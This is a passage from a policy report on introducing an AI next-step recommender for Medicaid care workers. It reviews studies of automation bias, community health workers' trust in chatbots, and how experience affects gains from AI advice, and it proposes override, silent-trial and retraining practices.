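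Their review of earlier research suggests another reason to be careful with the clinician trials. Researchers have mostly found over-reliance on algorithms in diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle know the correct answer, and rejection of algorithms in forecasting tasks, such as predicting sales or whether a defendant will appear in court. A recommender for Denise forecasts which kind of help will keep her out of hospital, so workers may reject its good advice more often than the diagnostic trials imply. However, this is a pattern in what researchers chose to study, and the Indian studies below show that lay health workers can also be very deferential.

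Staff must also look at the advice before they can accept or reject it. *Better Together?* (2025), a later field experiment in child protection, randomised 6,852 children with scores, so that the team discussing a report could see the algorithm's score for some children and not for others. The share of cases in which the team noted a score was about 73 percentage points higher when the score was available. But for roughly a quarter of the children whose scores were available, the notes contain no sign that the team looked at the score.

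Screen design, however, can push workers toward accepting a recommendation. Yoo and colleagues note that most people keep whatever option a screen has already selected, and they expect a hurried caseworker to be among the least likely to change it. Leaving the next-step field blank, with the recommender's suggestion beside it, would make acceptance a little more meaningful but require an extra tap for every member.

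### Deference among India's community health workers

India has about a million Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), local women with a few weeks of initial training. They visit pregnant women and new mothers, distribute contraceptives and encourage vaccination. Their standing in the community resembles that of a US community health worker, but the government pays them by task, and the AI tools researchers have tested with them mostly answer health questions or suggest diagnoses.

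Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 community health workers in rural India about how AI might affect their work. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) summarise the early research as finding that ASHAs were receptive to AI but often assumed it could not be wrong. Vota (2026), in *Community Health Workers Are Right to Distrust Artificial Intelligence Solutions*, describes research in Uttar Pradesh in which 12 workers said that if an app gave incorrect diagnoses, they would run the check again in the same app.

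Better explanations have not reliably helped community health workers judge AI advice. In one study that Sehgal and colleagues describe, ASHAs (community health workers in India) widely misread even simple pictures meant to explain an AI's prediction. In another, ASHAs preferred chatbot messages written as stories to plain information, but the stories led them to accept the advice uncritically in ambiguous cases. A Medicaid plan that asks its workers which format they prefer may therefore choose one that makes errors harder to spot.

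*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial deployment of a WhatsApp chatbot with 20 ASHAs and 15 of the nurse-midwives who supervise them. The bot used GPT-4 to answer questions from a set of government manuals and other documents that doctors had approved. When it could not find an answer, it said so, sent the question to several nurse-midwives and returned the answer that most of them gave.

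After two months, the ASHAs valued being able to ask basic or embarrassing questions in private. They generally trusted the answers, partly because the bot told them when it could not answer. They came to treat it as an authority, and its answers influenced families' decisions as well as their own.

This trust had some basis. In an earlier pilot, field staff from the partner organisation asked the bot 374 questions. It answered 299 and said "I don't know" to the other 75. The testers marked nine of the answers (3%) as inaccurate. At that rate, a worker who asked ten questions a week would get a wrong answer about once a month, which would give her little practice in recognising one. Three of the nine errors came from inconsistencies in the official documents, for example about doses, so checking the source would not always have helped.

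Most supervisors learned something from answering the questions, but they worried about the extra work and about being held responsible for what they told the bot. A Medicaid plan would create a similar queue of reviews if its recommender passed high-risk members to a nurse. The plan would then need to give that nurse time for the reviews and decide in advance who is responsible for the advice.

The contrast between Allegheny County's screeners and the ASHAs suggests that Medicaid workers will catch mistakes when they have their own information to check the advice against. Screeners could compare the score with a phone call and a family's records. ASHAs were often asking about things they did not know, so they had no way to check the answer. A community health worker is likely to notice if a recommender suggests a shelter that does not accept women, but may well accept bad advice about insulin.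 If so, the same worker will override too readily on some topics and too rarely on others, and an overall override rate will hide both problems. No study has tested this with Medicaid staff.

Workers who have local knowledge also do not always use it. In a study by Sehgal and colleagues, 20 ASHAs each received a phone call from an actor who asked for family planning advice and raised social or practical worries. Most often, the ASHAs returned to the health risks, contradicted the caller, promised unspecified help or listed medical options without explaining them. Fewer responses addressed the worry itself. The ASHAs may do better in their usual work, because the caller was a stranger and they described in interviews working with families over repeated visits. Even so, a plan cannot assume that its workers will make up for what a recommender misses just because they know the neighbourhood.

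The same ASHAs tried a chatbot designed for practising difficult conversations. Several suggested playing its audio to reluctant relatives instead. A Medicaid worker might similarly be tempted to tell Denise that "the system" wants her to deal with her diabetes first. Denise could then feel that she was refusing an official decision when she was only stating a preference. Sehgal and colleagues treat an informed refusal as a legitimate result of a conversation, and a care management team should too.

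### Surveillance, replacement and services that are not there

Vota argues that community health workers who distrust AI often have good reasons. A worker in rural Ethiopia may correctly diagnose pneumonia with an AI assistant and then have no amoxicillin to give. The US equivalent is a recommender that suggests housing help in a county where the waiting list closed last year. The worker has to either ignore the advice or raise hopes for help that isn't available.

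A few recommendations for unavailable services could damage trust in the rest. A worker who has dismissed "housing assistance" twenty times because there is no housing may start dismissing the software's good advice about missed medicines too. This is probably the easiest cause of distrust for a plan to fix, because local staff usually know which services have closed.

Fear of surveillance is harder to address because it may be justified. Vota cites a 2024 study of eastern India in which digital health platforms served largely to monitor workers. Medicaid software doesn't have to work that way, but any system that logs overrides also records which workers disagree with it most. If workers think managers will use this record against them, some will accept the recommendation on the screen and do something else at the visit. The log would then show a high acceptance rate but be wrong about what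 Denise received, and a recommender trained on it would learn from those errors.

There is less evidence on whether workers fear replacement. Okolo and colleagues' interviews in rural India covered the automation of workers' jobs, but opinions there may not match those in the United States, where companies openly discuss automating parts of the job. Patel lists "autonomous navigation" and "operational automation" among Waymark's aims. The slides describe these as guiding the right action and removing friction. That need not mean fewer workers, but a care coordinator who saw the headings could reasonably ask whether it does.

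Workers may be more interested in help with paperwork than in recommendations. IPHA, a public health association, advertised its September 2026 session, *AI for Community Health Workers* (2026), as covering practical uses such as drafting follow-up notes, translating materials, preparing for home visits and collecting referral information. None of these involves choosing which of a member's needs comes first. A plan that introduces a note-taking tool and a recommender together should ask workers about each separately, because those who are grateful for shorter paperwork may rate the whole package highly.

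The recommender could also add paperwork. Vota writes that no published study has measured the net effect of AI tools on community health workers' time. If each override required a two-minute explanation, a worker who overrode five recommendations a day would spend almost an hour a week writing explanations.

### What workers' organisations and members think

No US association of community health workers appears to have published a position on AI recommendations. The closest thing to a collective view is a Community Health Impact Coalition survey of more than 200 workers in 12 countries. According to Last Mile Health, 80% of them already used AI in their daily work, half had received little or no training, and one in six did not feel confident about when to question or override it.

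The last figure probably understates the problem. The workers in Uttar Pradesh who would have used the same app to check a wrong diagnosis might have said they felt confident. A plan would learn more by showing workers a few recommendations, some wrong, and asking what they would do.

Last Mile Health says programmes should encourage workers to question and override recommendations that go against their judgement. Vota similarly wants tools that workers can contest. Both positions are sensible, but neither comes from a body that represents workers, and little research supports them. Miller mapped 38 AI programmes for community health workers in 27 countries and reports that 58% used language models or other generative AI, and that nobody had evaluated any of those tools in a randomised trial.

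Members' views are even less well documented. Researchers do not seem to have asked people on Medicaid how they feel about using software to decide who gets a call or visit. In the closest study, *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, Eisner, Ball and colleagues (2026) interviewed 58 people in the United Kingdom about a more sensitive use of prediction, a planned system that would use phone questionnaires and sensor data to warn of a relapse.

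Participants accepted that the system would make mistakes at first, but they expected it to improve and wanted its makers to be open about how often it was wrong. One compared repeated false alarms to "the boy who cried wolf". Participants wanted someone who knew their circumstances to interpret each alert, and they wanted to choose whether to use the system and share their data. Their trust in the system also depended on their relationship with the clinical team.

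They feared that the team might overreact to an alert, by hospitalizing or overmedicating them, or might do nothing. The first fear may be weaker among Medicaid members, because an outreach call is much less threatening than a hospital admission. The second applies directly to them. A plan can place Denise in a high-risk tier, try to phone her and never reach her, so that from her point of view the prediction achieves nothing.

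People who have experienced discrimination in health care may judge these systems by who controls them. *Promise or Peril?* (Parker, Vardoulakis and Harrington, 2026) examines Black adults' views of AI in health and raises the problem of having to trust healthcare providers to use it fairly. A community health worker who has earned a member's confidence can make that trust easier. *Measuring Clients' Satisfaction and Trust in Community Health Workers* (Rokicki, Won and Kantor, 2026) describes consistent engagement, shared cultural experience and respectful care as part of what these workers offer. But the worker also gets blamed for the software's mistakes, such as when a prompt leads the worker to ask a member why she skipped an appointment that she attended.

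Some members will need a community health worker or coordinator to help them use the technology. *AI-assisted hierarchical primary care and health equity among older adults* (Cheng and Jia, 2026) compared 210 older patients at Chinese primary care institutions that used AI for triage, follow-up and risk warnings with 210 at similar institutions that did not. Patients at the AI institutions had 69% higher odds of having their chronic disease under control. The researchers do not claim that AI caused the difference, because institutions that adopt it may be better in other ways. In interviews, staff said that older people with weak digital skills often needed their help to benefit. A plan that relies on automated messages to save staff time should allow for the time staff will spend explaining those messages to members who call back.

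Members may also see advantages that staff overlook. Some of the people Eisner and colleagues interviewed thought an algorithm could direct care to those who needed it most and reduce human bias in assessments. A plan should therefore not assume that Denise would rather have a worker decide alone. It could tell her that software helped choose whom to call, then ask what she prefers.

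## How experience changes who gains from a recommendation

A recommender gives the same advice to a worker who started last month and to one who has done the job for ten years. How much each gains depends on how often they would choose well without the recommender and how well they can tell good advice from bad.

### Four kinds of experience

"Team experience" can mean years in the job, knowledge of a community, time spent with the tool, or how long the team has worked together. One person can have a lot of one kind and none of another. A woman who has lived in a neighborhood for thirty years may be in her first week as a community health worker there, and a nurse with fifteen years of practice may never have used the tool.

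Each kind of experience could affect decisions differently. Years in the job give a worker past cases to compare with Denise's, while knowledge of the community helps them notice that a recommended food bank has closed. Time with the tool can teach them where it goes wrong, or get them out of the habit of checking its recommendations. Teammates who have worked together for years know which colleague to ask about eviction notices.

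Researchers have measured the effects of years in the job and time using a tool in call centres, IT support and radiology. The evidence on local knowledge is indirect. Allegheny County's hotline screeners, who could look up a family's history, were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. None of the studies below measured how long a team had worked together. Basu and colleagues did not break down SARSA's simulated benefit by staff experience.

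### Why newer workers might gain most

Staff learn mostly from experience which of a member's needs to put first, and Basu and colleagues see a recommender as a way to pass that experience on to new workers. A worker in her first month may never have met a member whose diabetes worsened because they had no fridge for their insulin, but the records of several hundred colleagues' cases may include a few such members.

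Customer support provides good field evidence for this argument. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 agents at a software firm as the firm introduced an assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. With the assistant, they solved 15% more problems per hour on average.

The gains went mostly to newer and less skilled agents. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before. Agents with under a month in the job solved about 0.7 more problems per hour, from a baseline of roughly two. Those with over a year in the job did not solve more, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience.

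Managers decided who got the assistant first, so the main comparison was not randomised. However, the gains were similar for 22 agents the firm chose at random for an early pilot.

Some of this advantage may not transfer to care management. The assistant wrote replies that a new agent could send at once, but a new worker given the recommendation "chronic condition support" would still have to work out what to say to Denise about insulin. The assistant also spread the habits of the best agents, while a design like HACO, which appears to imitate whatever staff did, would spread the habits of the worst as well. If recruits made half of the recorded decisions, the next recruits would partly be learning from people who knew little more than they did.

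### When the newest workers gain nothing

Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, found a different pattern among 154 IT support workers. The workers tried to solve technical problems with and without a tool that searched roughly 7,000 sets of instructions and listed the most likely solutions. Its top suggestion was right about 90% of the time. Overall, workers solved about as many problems with the tool as without it.

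Only workers with a moderate number of years in IT did significantly better with the tool. The most experienced did about the same, and the least experienced did slightly worse. Both groups often ignored correct advice, but apparently for different reasons. The least experienced had trouble judging and using the suggestions, since they still had to check details such as a server address before running a solution. The most experienced trusted their own understanding of the systems and felt more accountable for any damage the tool might cause.

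The IT workers had one hour of training and one four-hour session, while the support agents used their assistant for months. With more practice, the newest IT workers might have caught up. But a care management recommender resembles the IT tool because someone still has to turn its suggestion into action, so a plan should not expect the recommender to replace basic training.

*Friend or Foe?* describes a field study of medical chart coders, who turn patients' records into standard codes. Coders who had done more of the specific task gained more from an AI tool, but senior coders gained less than junior ones. The researchers attribute the smaller gain among senior coders to lower trust in the AI, probably because they had broader responsibilities. A worker's job title may therefore be a poorer guide to how well they will use advice about Denise's insulin than the number of members with diabetes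 they have helped.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

Newer workers may also be the least able to spot bad advice, and most experiments with medical images support this concern. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists much more than experienced ones.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases. Each report included an AI estimate of cancer risk, and some estimates were deliberately wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a test in which nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. The AI marked some aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) that were not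 there.

| Task | What the researchers measured | Least experienced group | Most experienced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Accuracy with right advice, then with wrong advice | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| Breast imaging reports | Correct plan for the patient with right advice, then with wrong advice | 77.3% → 45.3% | 90.7% → 89.3% |
| Brain scans | Scans rated normal without AI, then with a false AI finding | 63.3% → 23.3% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

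The first two comparisons overstate the harm, because part of each fall comes from losing good advice. The studies are also small, with the residents split into two groups of ten. The wrong risk estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, which an advanced resident could easily notice, and a recommender's mistakes will seldom be so obvious. Advanced residents typically rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at 1 out of 5, while early-stage residents rated it at 3.

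*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports another experiment, in which correct AI advice raised radiography students' accuracy by 13.0 points, about the same as the 13.4 for all participants. Incorrect advice lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points, compared with 4.8 for all participants. As a rough estimate from these figures, the AI has to be right in at least 42% of cases for students to benefit overall (9.6 ÷ 22.6), compared with 26% for the whole group (4.8 ÷ 18.2).

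*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* reports a pilot in which radiologists' errors did not differ significantly with their experience of reading mammograms. But in most of these experiments the newer readers lost more, so anyone who expects new workers to benefit most should also expect them to catch the fewest mistakes.

### Knowing when to defer

Years of service are only a rough guide to how people use advice. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested two more direct measures, ability and calibration, in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, which *Management Science* published in 2026. Ability is how often a person is right without help. Calibration is how closely their confidence matches their accuracy, so a well-calibrated person who is 75% sure on average is right about 75% of the time.

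The researchers showed 732 people 160 photographs and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. Some participants also saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. Seeing its estimates raised participants' accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from about 65.5%.

People with low ability gained more, as in the call centre. Among people of equal ability, the better calibrated gained more. A one-standard-deviation improvement in calibration, roughly the gap between an average person and someone in the top sixth, added about 1.4 points to the gain. People who were poor at the task and knew it gained almost 10 points.

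Poor calibration hurt participants' performance. Underconfident participants deferred to the AI, so they did relatively badly when it was wrong. Overconfident participants, almost 80% of the total, did relatively badly when it was right. Of those with the AI, 68% did worse than they would have by copying its answers.

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) tested the same idea on 227 radiologists. Lower accuracy and better calibration again went with larger gains, but the effects were small. AI raised average accuracy by 0.52 points, from 90.09% to 90.61%, and radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 0.49 points. The calibration link became statistically uncertain in several of Martin's checks, including one that used a different measure of calibration. Martin also co-wrote the original study, so an independent test would be useful.

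Calibration is still worth considering for a care management programme because staff may be able to learn it quickly. Caplin and colleagues cite training that improved it in under an hour. A supervisor could ask new workers to choose a next step for past cases, say how sure they are, and compare their answers with those of experienced colleagues. A recruit who feels 80% sure but agrees with those colleagues only half the time may need to consult the tool even when fairly confident.

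### A new worker and an experienced one

Suppose an expert panel could identify the best next step for each member, taking the member's wishes into account. In this example, the recommender picks that step in 65% of cases, a new worker in 50%, and an experienced worker in 75%. Suppose also that the recommender's errors are independent of the worker's, so it is right equally often whether or not the worker is.

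| Out of 100 cases | New worker | Experienced worker |
|---|---|---|
| Both worker and tool are right | 32.5 | 48.75 |
| Only the tool is right | 32.5 | 16.25 |
| Only the worker is right | 17.5 | 26.25 |
| Neither is right | 17.5 | 8.75 |
| Right choices if the worker ignores the tool | 50 | 75 |
| Right choices if the worker always follows the tool | 65 | 65 |

Always following the tool gains the new worker 15 points and costs the experienced worker 10. But most people will sometimes follow the tool and sometimes not. Their accuracy then depends on *c*, the share of cases in which they side with the right answer when exactly one of the two is right:

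New worker: accuracy = 0.325 + 0.50*c*

Experienced worker: accuracy = 0.4875 + 0.425*c*

The new worker beats the 65% from always following the recommendation only if *c* exceeds 0.65. The experienced worker beats the 75% from working alone only if *c* exceeds 0.2625 ÷ 0.425, or about 0.62.

These targets are hard to meet. If both workers side with the right answer 60% of the time, the new worker is right in 62.5% of cases, which is much better than working alone but worse than always following the recommendation. The experienced worker is right in 74.25%, slightly worse than working alone. At 70%, the new worker is right in 67.5% of cases and the experienced worker in 78.5%, so both beat their targets. The experienced worker therefore needs good judgement about the advice to gain anything from it, whereas mediocre judgement is enough for the new worker to gain.

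Assuming independent errors favors the tool, because a recommender that learns from staff records will probably make some of the same errors as the staff. Suppose that, of 100 cases, the tool and the experienced worker are both right in 55 and both wrong in 15, only the tool is right in 10, and only the worker is right in 20. Their separate accuracies are still 65% and 75%, but the most the worker can gain falls from about 16 points to 10, and *c* now has to exceed 0.67.

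Nobody knows the real percentages for SARSA or any other care management recommender. If the tool were right in only 45% of cases, even the new worker would do worse by always following it. A plan should therefore have evidence that its tool outperforms new staff before encouraging them to defer to it.

### How behaviour changes with use

How workers respond to recommendations in the first month may poorly predict how they respond in the sixth. In the call centre, agents with more than a year's experience initially followed 30% of suggestions, compared with 37% for agents with less than three months' experience. After five months, the two groups followed them about equally often. The most skilled agents also followed more suggestions over time, but this did not help them solve more problems and slightly lowered the quality of their work. A plan that runs a six-week pilot could wrongly conclude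 that its experienced workers will keep following fewer suggestions than newer ones.

Wang and Baiocchi point out that the remedy depends on whether advice becomes more or less helpful as workers gain experience. If advice makes decisions worse at first but better with practice, workers should practise on realistic cases before they use it with members. If the benefit fades, refresher training may help, or the software could show advice only where workers are most likely to need it.

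To measure how experience changes the benefit workers get from a tool, Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some workers have the tool throughout, others never have it, and the rest gain or lose it at set times. A Medicaid plan can then compare workers on their first day with the tool and workers who have had it for months. Switching advice on and off at random for each case would blur this comparison, because a worker who saw advice on Monday may approach Tuesday's unassisted case differently. However, fewer workers contribute to the estimate of the tool's overall benefit, so the design suits large programmes. Wang and Baiocchi tested it in simulations, not in a workplace.

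Workers can also lose skill if a tool makes part of their job unnecessary. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other changes over the same period could have contributed, and the review classes the result as a signal, not a demonstrated effect. In a randomised trial covered by the same review, AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8% while it was in use.

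The call centre results suggest that people can also learn from a tool. When software failures cut off the suggestions, agents who had used the assistant for three months handled chats faster than they had before they started using it, while agents who had used it for one month were hardly any faster. The improvement appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. However, these results measure only speed, and the failures were rare and may have affected unusual kinds of chat.

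The difference may come from how much the advice teaches. A suggested reply shows an agent how to handle a problem, and the customer's answer shows whether it worked. A box around a growth shows a doctor where it is, but not how to search for one. A recommender that displays "housing assistance" with no reason is more like the box. Experienced workers might lose some skill at ranking needs, and new workers might never develop it.

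### What a programme should decide

If everyone in the worked example always follows the tool, overall accuracy improves only when new workers handle more than 40% of cases. At 40%, their 15-point gain balances the 10-point loss among experienced staff. If new workers handle 30% of cases, overall accuracy falls by 2.5 points, but showing the advice only to them would raise it by 4.5 points.

Experienced workers could still get advice when they ask for it or when they face a need they seldom deal with. In the call centre, the assistant shortened chats by 15% for the problems an agent had met least often and by 10% for those the agent knew best. A worker with ten years of experience in housing might therefore benefit from advice about insulin.

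A plan can check who needs the tool by asking staff to choose next steps for past cases that a panel has already judged. It should compare groups of workers rather than individuals. One worker's score on 40 cases has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, too wide to tell 65% from 75%. With 400 cases spread over a group, the margin is about 5 points, or somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be alike.

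If staff record their own choice before seeing the recommendation, a plan can see when advice changed a decision and when the worker already agreed. It can also count how often the tool and the worker disagree, which is most of what the calculation above requires. Choosing first also gives new workers practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which students learned more when they tried maths problems before seeing a language model's answers.

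Recording a first choice before seeing the recommendation takes time and may make overconfident workers reluctant to change their minds. A sensible compromise is to ask new workers to record one on most cases during their first few months, and other workers on a small random share of cases. If each entry takes 30 seconds and a new worker makes ten decisions a day, this adds at most five minutes to their day.

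For new workers, the advice they accept is a bigger risk than the advice they override, but supervisors naturally look at overrides because those are where someone departed from the system. If the new worker in the example accepts everything, 35 of 100 decisions will be wrong, and the worker alone would have chosen correctly in half of those.

The reviewer should be an experienced community health worker who knows the area, with a nurse available for medical questions. The reviewer should choose a next step before seeing the tool's and the new worker's choices, because wrong suggestions mislead experts too. A reviewer who is right 75% of the time would reach the right answer in about 26 of the 35 wrong cases but would disagree with about 16 of the 65 correct ones. A disagreement should therefore lead to a conversation with the new worker, not automatically reverse the decision.

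### Turnover and what the tool learns next

Staff turnover can change a recommender's value even if the software stays the same. When new hires replace experienced workers, unassisted decisions get worse, so the tool has more room to help. The organisation also loses people who could spot the tool's mistakes. A plan that measured the benefit with a settled team should measure it again after losing a third of its staff.

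Basu and colleagues recommend retraining the model every year with new data, but many of the decisions in that data will be ones the recommender suggested. If staff followed SARSA 70% of the time and otherwise chose as before, housing help would fall from 10% of decisions to about 5% (0.7 × SARSA's 3% + 0.3 × the staff's 10%). The next model would then have about half as many examples for learning when housing help works.

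Substance use support, however, would rise from almost nothing to about 18% of decisions, which would give the model more data on the action it had recommended with the least evidence. The records become more informative about the actions the tool recommends, but less so about others. New workers who accept nearly all advice speed up this process, while experienced workers who depart from it for good reasons slow it down.

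Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a similar worry about the best agents they studied, whose conversations help train the assistant. As those agents follow more of its suggestions, they contribute fewer ideas of their own, although the researchers saw no decline in the assistant's quality during the study.

Workers who know the tool well can distort the records in another way. Basu and colleagues warn that staff may learn which inputs produce the recommendation they want. A worker who is sure that Denise needs housing help might exaggerate her housing problem until the tool recommends it, and the next model would be trained on a false description of her. Basu and colleagues recommend random audits to catch this. A plan can also remove much of the temptation by making it easy to override the tool and give the real reason.

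Before each retraining, the plan should label past decisions by whether the worker had seen the AI's advice, whether they followed it, and how long they had been in the job. It can then check whether the new model is learning from experienced workers' judgement or mostly from the previous model's recommendations. Having some workers, such as experienced staff, make some decisions without AI advice would preserve independent examples for training.

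## Setting the rules for overrides, and monitoring the tool in use

A plan can introduce a recommender in four steps: decide what the tool may advise on, run it silently alongside usual practice, pilot it with a few teams, and then extend it, hold it at that size or stop. Nobody appears to have tested this sequence in Medicaid care management, and evidence from the rest of medicine is limited. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) screened 628 records for studies of clinical AI after development. Only 18 qualified, many of them in radiology, and few followed a tool in live use.

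### Deciding what the tool may advise on

In their FG-FARL paper, Basu and colleagues list the decisions a care team makes each week: whom to contact, by which channel, how intensively, and when to follow up. SARSA covers another, which need to address first. A plan could take advice on all of these from the start, which would save the most staff time. The decisions also depend on one another. For example, a home visit makes more sense if the worker needs to see someone's housing.

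Errors can add up. The software might rank Denise low, suggest a text instead of a visit, and set her follow-up for six weeks later. Each suggestion looks minor, but together they could leave her without help for two months. If she then went into hospital, the plan would struggle to tell which suggestion was at fault. It is safer to begin with suggestions about the order in which to address needs, and only for members whom a worker is already due to contact. A worker who is talking to Denise may then notice a poor suggestion.

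The plan should also state that the tool may not end an authorised service, close a case, change a medicine or handle a crisis. Basu and colleagues describe how coordinators at Waymark refer members to specialised teams for mental health, substance use or complex cases. The tool could suggest such a referral, but a person should make it. The plan should also limit when the tool can suggest "watchful waiting", for example, only if someone has spoken to the member in the past 30 days.

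If the scope is wrong, workers will keep getting suggestions they have no authority to carry out. Managers may start using the output for other purposes, such as deciding who gets one of the plan's few housing places.

### Running it silently

Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review of silent trials, in which staff never see the AI's output. The review found no formal guidelines for these trials and huge variation in how researchers run them. Some trials reported only measures of little clinical use. A plan therefore has to choose which questions its own silent trial will answer.

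*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists useful things to monitor in cardiology, including missing data, delays, results by subgroup, and how often the model cannot support a patient. For a recommender, the plan would also count members who get no suggestion.

A silent run is worth doing, even though it costs money for months without helping anyone, because tools often do worse on live data than their developers expected. El Arab and colleagues describe one whose performance deteriorated markedly in its first silent trial. A silent run also lets a plan fix settings before they affect anyone, as the British hospital project in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* did.

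A silent trial need not take long. Twenty workers who each make ten decisions a day produce 4,000 comparisons in 20 working days. *The silent trial* advises checking that there will be enough patients, which matters most for actions the tool rarely recommends. An action recommended 1% of the time would come up only 40 times in those 4,000 comparisons.

One warning sign would be the tool suggesting an action far more often than staff choose it, as SARSA did with substance use support. If that happens, someone should read a sample of charts before launch.

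A silent run cannot show whether the tool saves time or changes decisions. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out the same limit in pathology. Once the obvious faults are fixed, the plan will learn little from running the tool silently for another six months.

### What the worker sees

Basu and colleagues recommend that the screen show a clear rationale, a confidence indicator and an easy way to override the suggestion. It should also show how old the data are. For Denise, the screen might read: "Suggested: diabetes support. Why: no insulin collected since 3 October. Housing help was a close second. Pharmacy claims to 20 October; address last checked in June."

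The reason shown on the screen needs testing because SARSA's network produces only nine numbers. Any explanation is added afterwards, and it can sound plausible without being what drove the recommendation. A vendor can check this by deleting the stated fact from the data and running the model again. If the screen cites Denise's missed insulin, but the tool recommends diabetes support just as strongly without that fact, the stated reason is wrong.

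Uncertainty is hard to express honestly. The software can support claims such as "close call with housing help" and "few similar past cases," but "82% confident" would suggest that the advice is right 82% of the time, which nobody has measured.

Dates let a worker judge whether a fact still applies. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert about suicidal thoughts. The alert relied on diagnoses in the patient's problem list, such as depression, rather than on the reason for the current admission. A recommender that treats a diagnosis from six years ago as current could have the same problem.

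### Recording an override in seconds

A worker should be able to override a recommendation with two taps, one for the reason and one for what they did instead. If each override takes five seconds, five a day take less than half a minute.

The wording of the override reasons determines what the plan can learn from them. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports how clinicians responded to 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in people with kidney disease. They overrode 742, and for 650 of those (88%) they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". These options record what the clinician meant to do next, but reveal little about whether the advice was wrong. Clinicians who disagreed with the recommendation had to type a comment to say so.

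Five reasons would cover most overrides in care management, and each calls for a different response:

| Reason | Example | Who acts on it | How to treat it in retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member declined | Denise doesn't want to discuss diabetes today | The worker, who offers something else | As her preference, not as evidence that diabetes support fails |
| Service unavailable | The housing list has closed | Whoever maintains the list of services | Block the suggestion in that area until the service reopens |
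| Record wrong | She collected her insulin from another pharmacy | The data team | Correct the record before using the case |
| More urgent need | She has to move out by Friday | The supervisor, who looks for patterns | Add the missing fact and keep the worker's choice |
| Outside my role | The suggestion involves changing an insulin dose | A nurse, the same day | Fix the rule that sent it to this worker |

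The list of override reasons also needs an "other" choice, with an optional comment. If workers choose "other" for more than about a tenth of overrides, the plan should read the comments and add a reason to the list.

The tool should have a separate "Later" button, because a worker who deals with housing today and plans to discuss insulin next week has not rejected the advice about diabetes. In the blood pressure study, clinicians responded to 15% of alerts by asking for a reminder at the next visit. The software should also log an acceptance only after the worker has acted on the recommendation. Otherwise, a worker who taps "accept" in the car, then finds Denise packing her bags and changes plans, will leave a false record.

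### Who decides when they disagree

Basu and colleagues call for clear escalation procedures when a recommendation conflicts with clinical judgement or a patient's wishes, but do not set any out. A workable rule is that the member decides whether to accept help and, if nothing is medically urgent, which need comes first. The worker decides what to offer and can override the tool without permission. If delay could be dangerous, for example because the member has run out of insulin, the worker calls a nurse, who decides what clinical help to offer that day. The member can still refuse it.

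It makes more sense for a plan to review a sample of overrides afterwards than to have a supervisor approve every one first. Prior approval is best reserved for a few cases, such as postponing contact with someone who has just left hospital. Requiring it for every override might catch careless ones, but it would also make accepting a recommendation quicker than disagreeing, so busy workers might accept recommendations they doubt. The supervisor may also know less about the member than the worker does.

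Managers can undo override rules by setting targets. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, investigated an algorithm from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company, that predicted how long older patients would need nursing home care. The company called it a guide, but David Lipschutz of the Center for Medicare Advocacy told them that in practice it became "a hard-and-fast rule".

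HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* reports that internal documents showed a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. UnitedHealth disputes the claims in the resulting lawsuit and says the algorithm does not dictate how long patients stay, according to The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth’s $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors*. The dispute concerns payment for care in private Medicare plans, where the stakes are different. Still, a Medicaid plan can avoid putting the same pressure on staff by never setting a target for how often they accept recommendations and by keeping individual override rates out of performance reviews.

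### When Denise reports anxiety

Suppose Denise tells the worker that she feels anxious and can't sleep, but the screen suggests substance use support. The reason shown is an emergency visit in August that the hospital coded as alcohol-related, with a note that there are few similar past cases. A team using SARSA would probably see this kind of disagreement often, because SARSA seldom recommended mental health support.

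The worker should start with what Denise has said, asking how long she has felt this way and whether she is safe. If she mentions thoughts of suicide, the worker follows the crisis procedure and ignores the tool. Otherwise, the worker asks whether she minds a few questions about alcohol and drugs, in the words they would use with anyone who sleeps badly. They should not tell her that the tool flagged her for a drinking problem.

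What happens next depends on her answer:

- Denise says she drinks every night to get to sleep and wants to cut down. The worker accepts the suggestion but calls the nurse before agreeing a plan, because stopping suddenly can be dangerous for a heavy drinker and alcohol can cause low blood sugar in someone on insulin. The worker also books a mental health appointment.
- She drinks but doesn't want help with it. The worker records "member declined", offers help with her anxiety, and asks whether they may raise it again.
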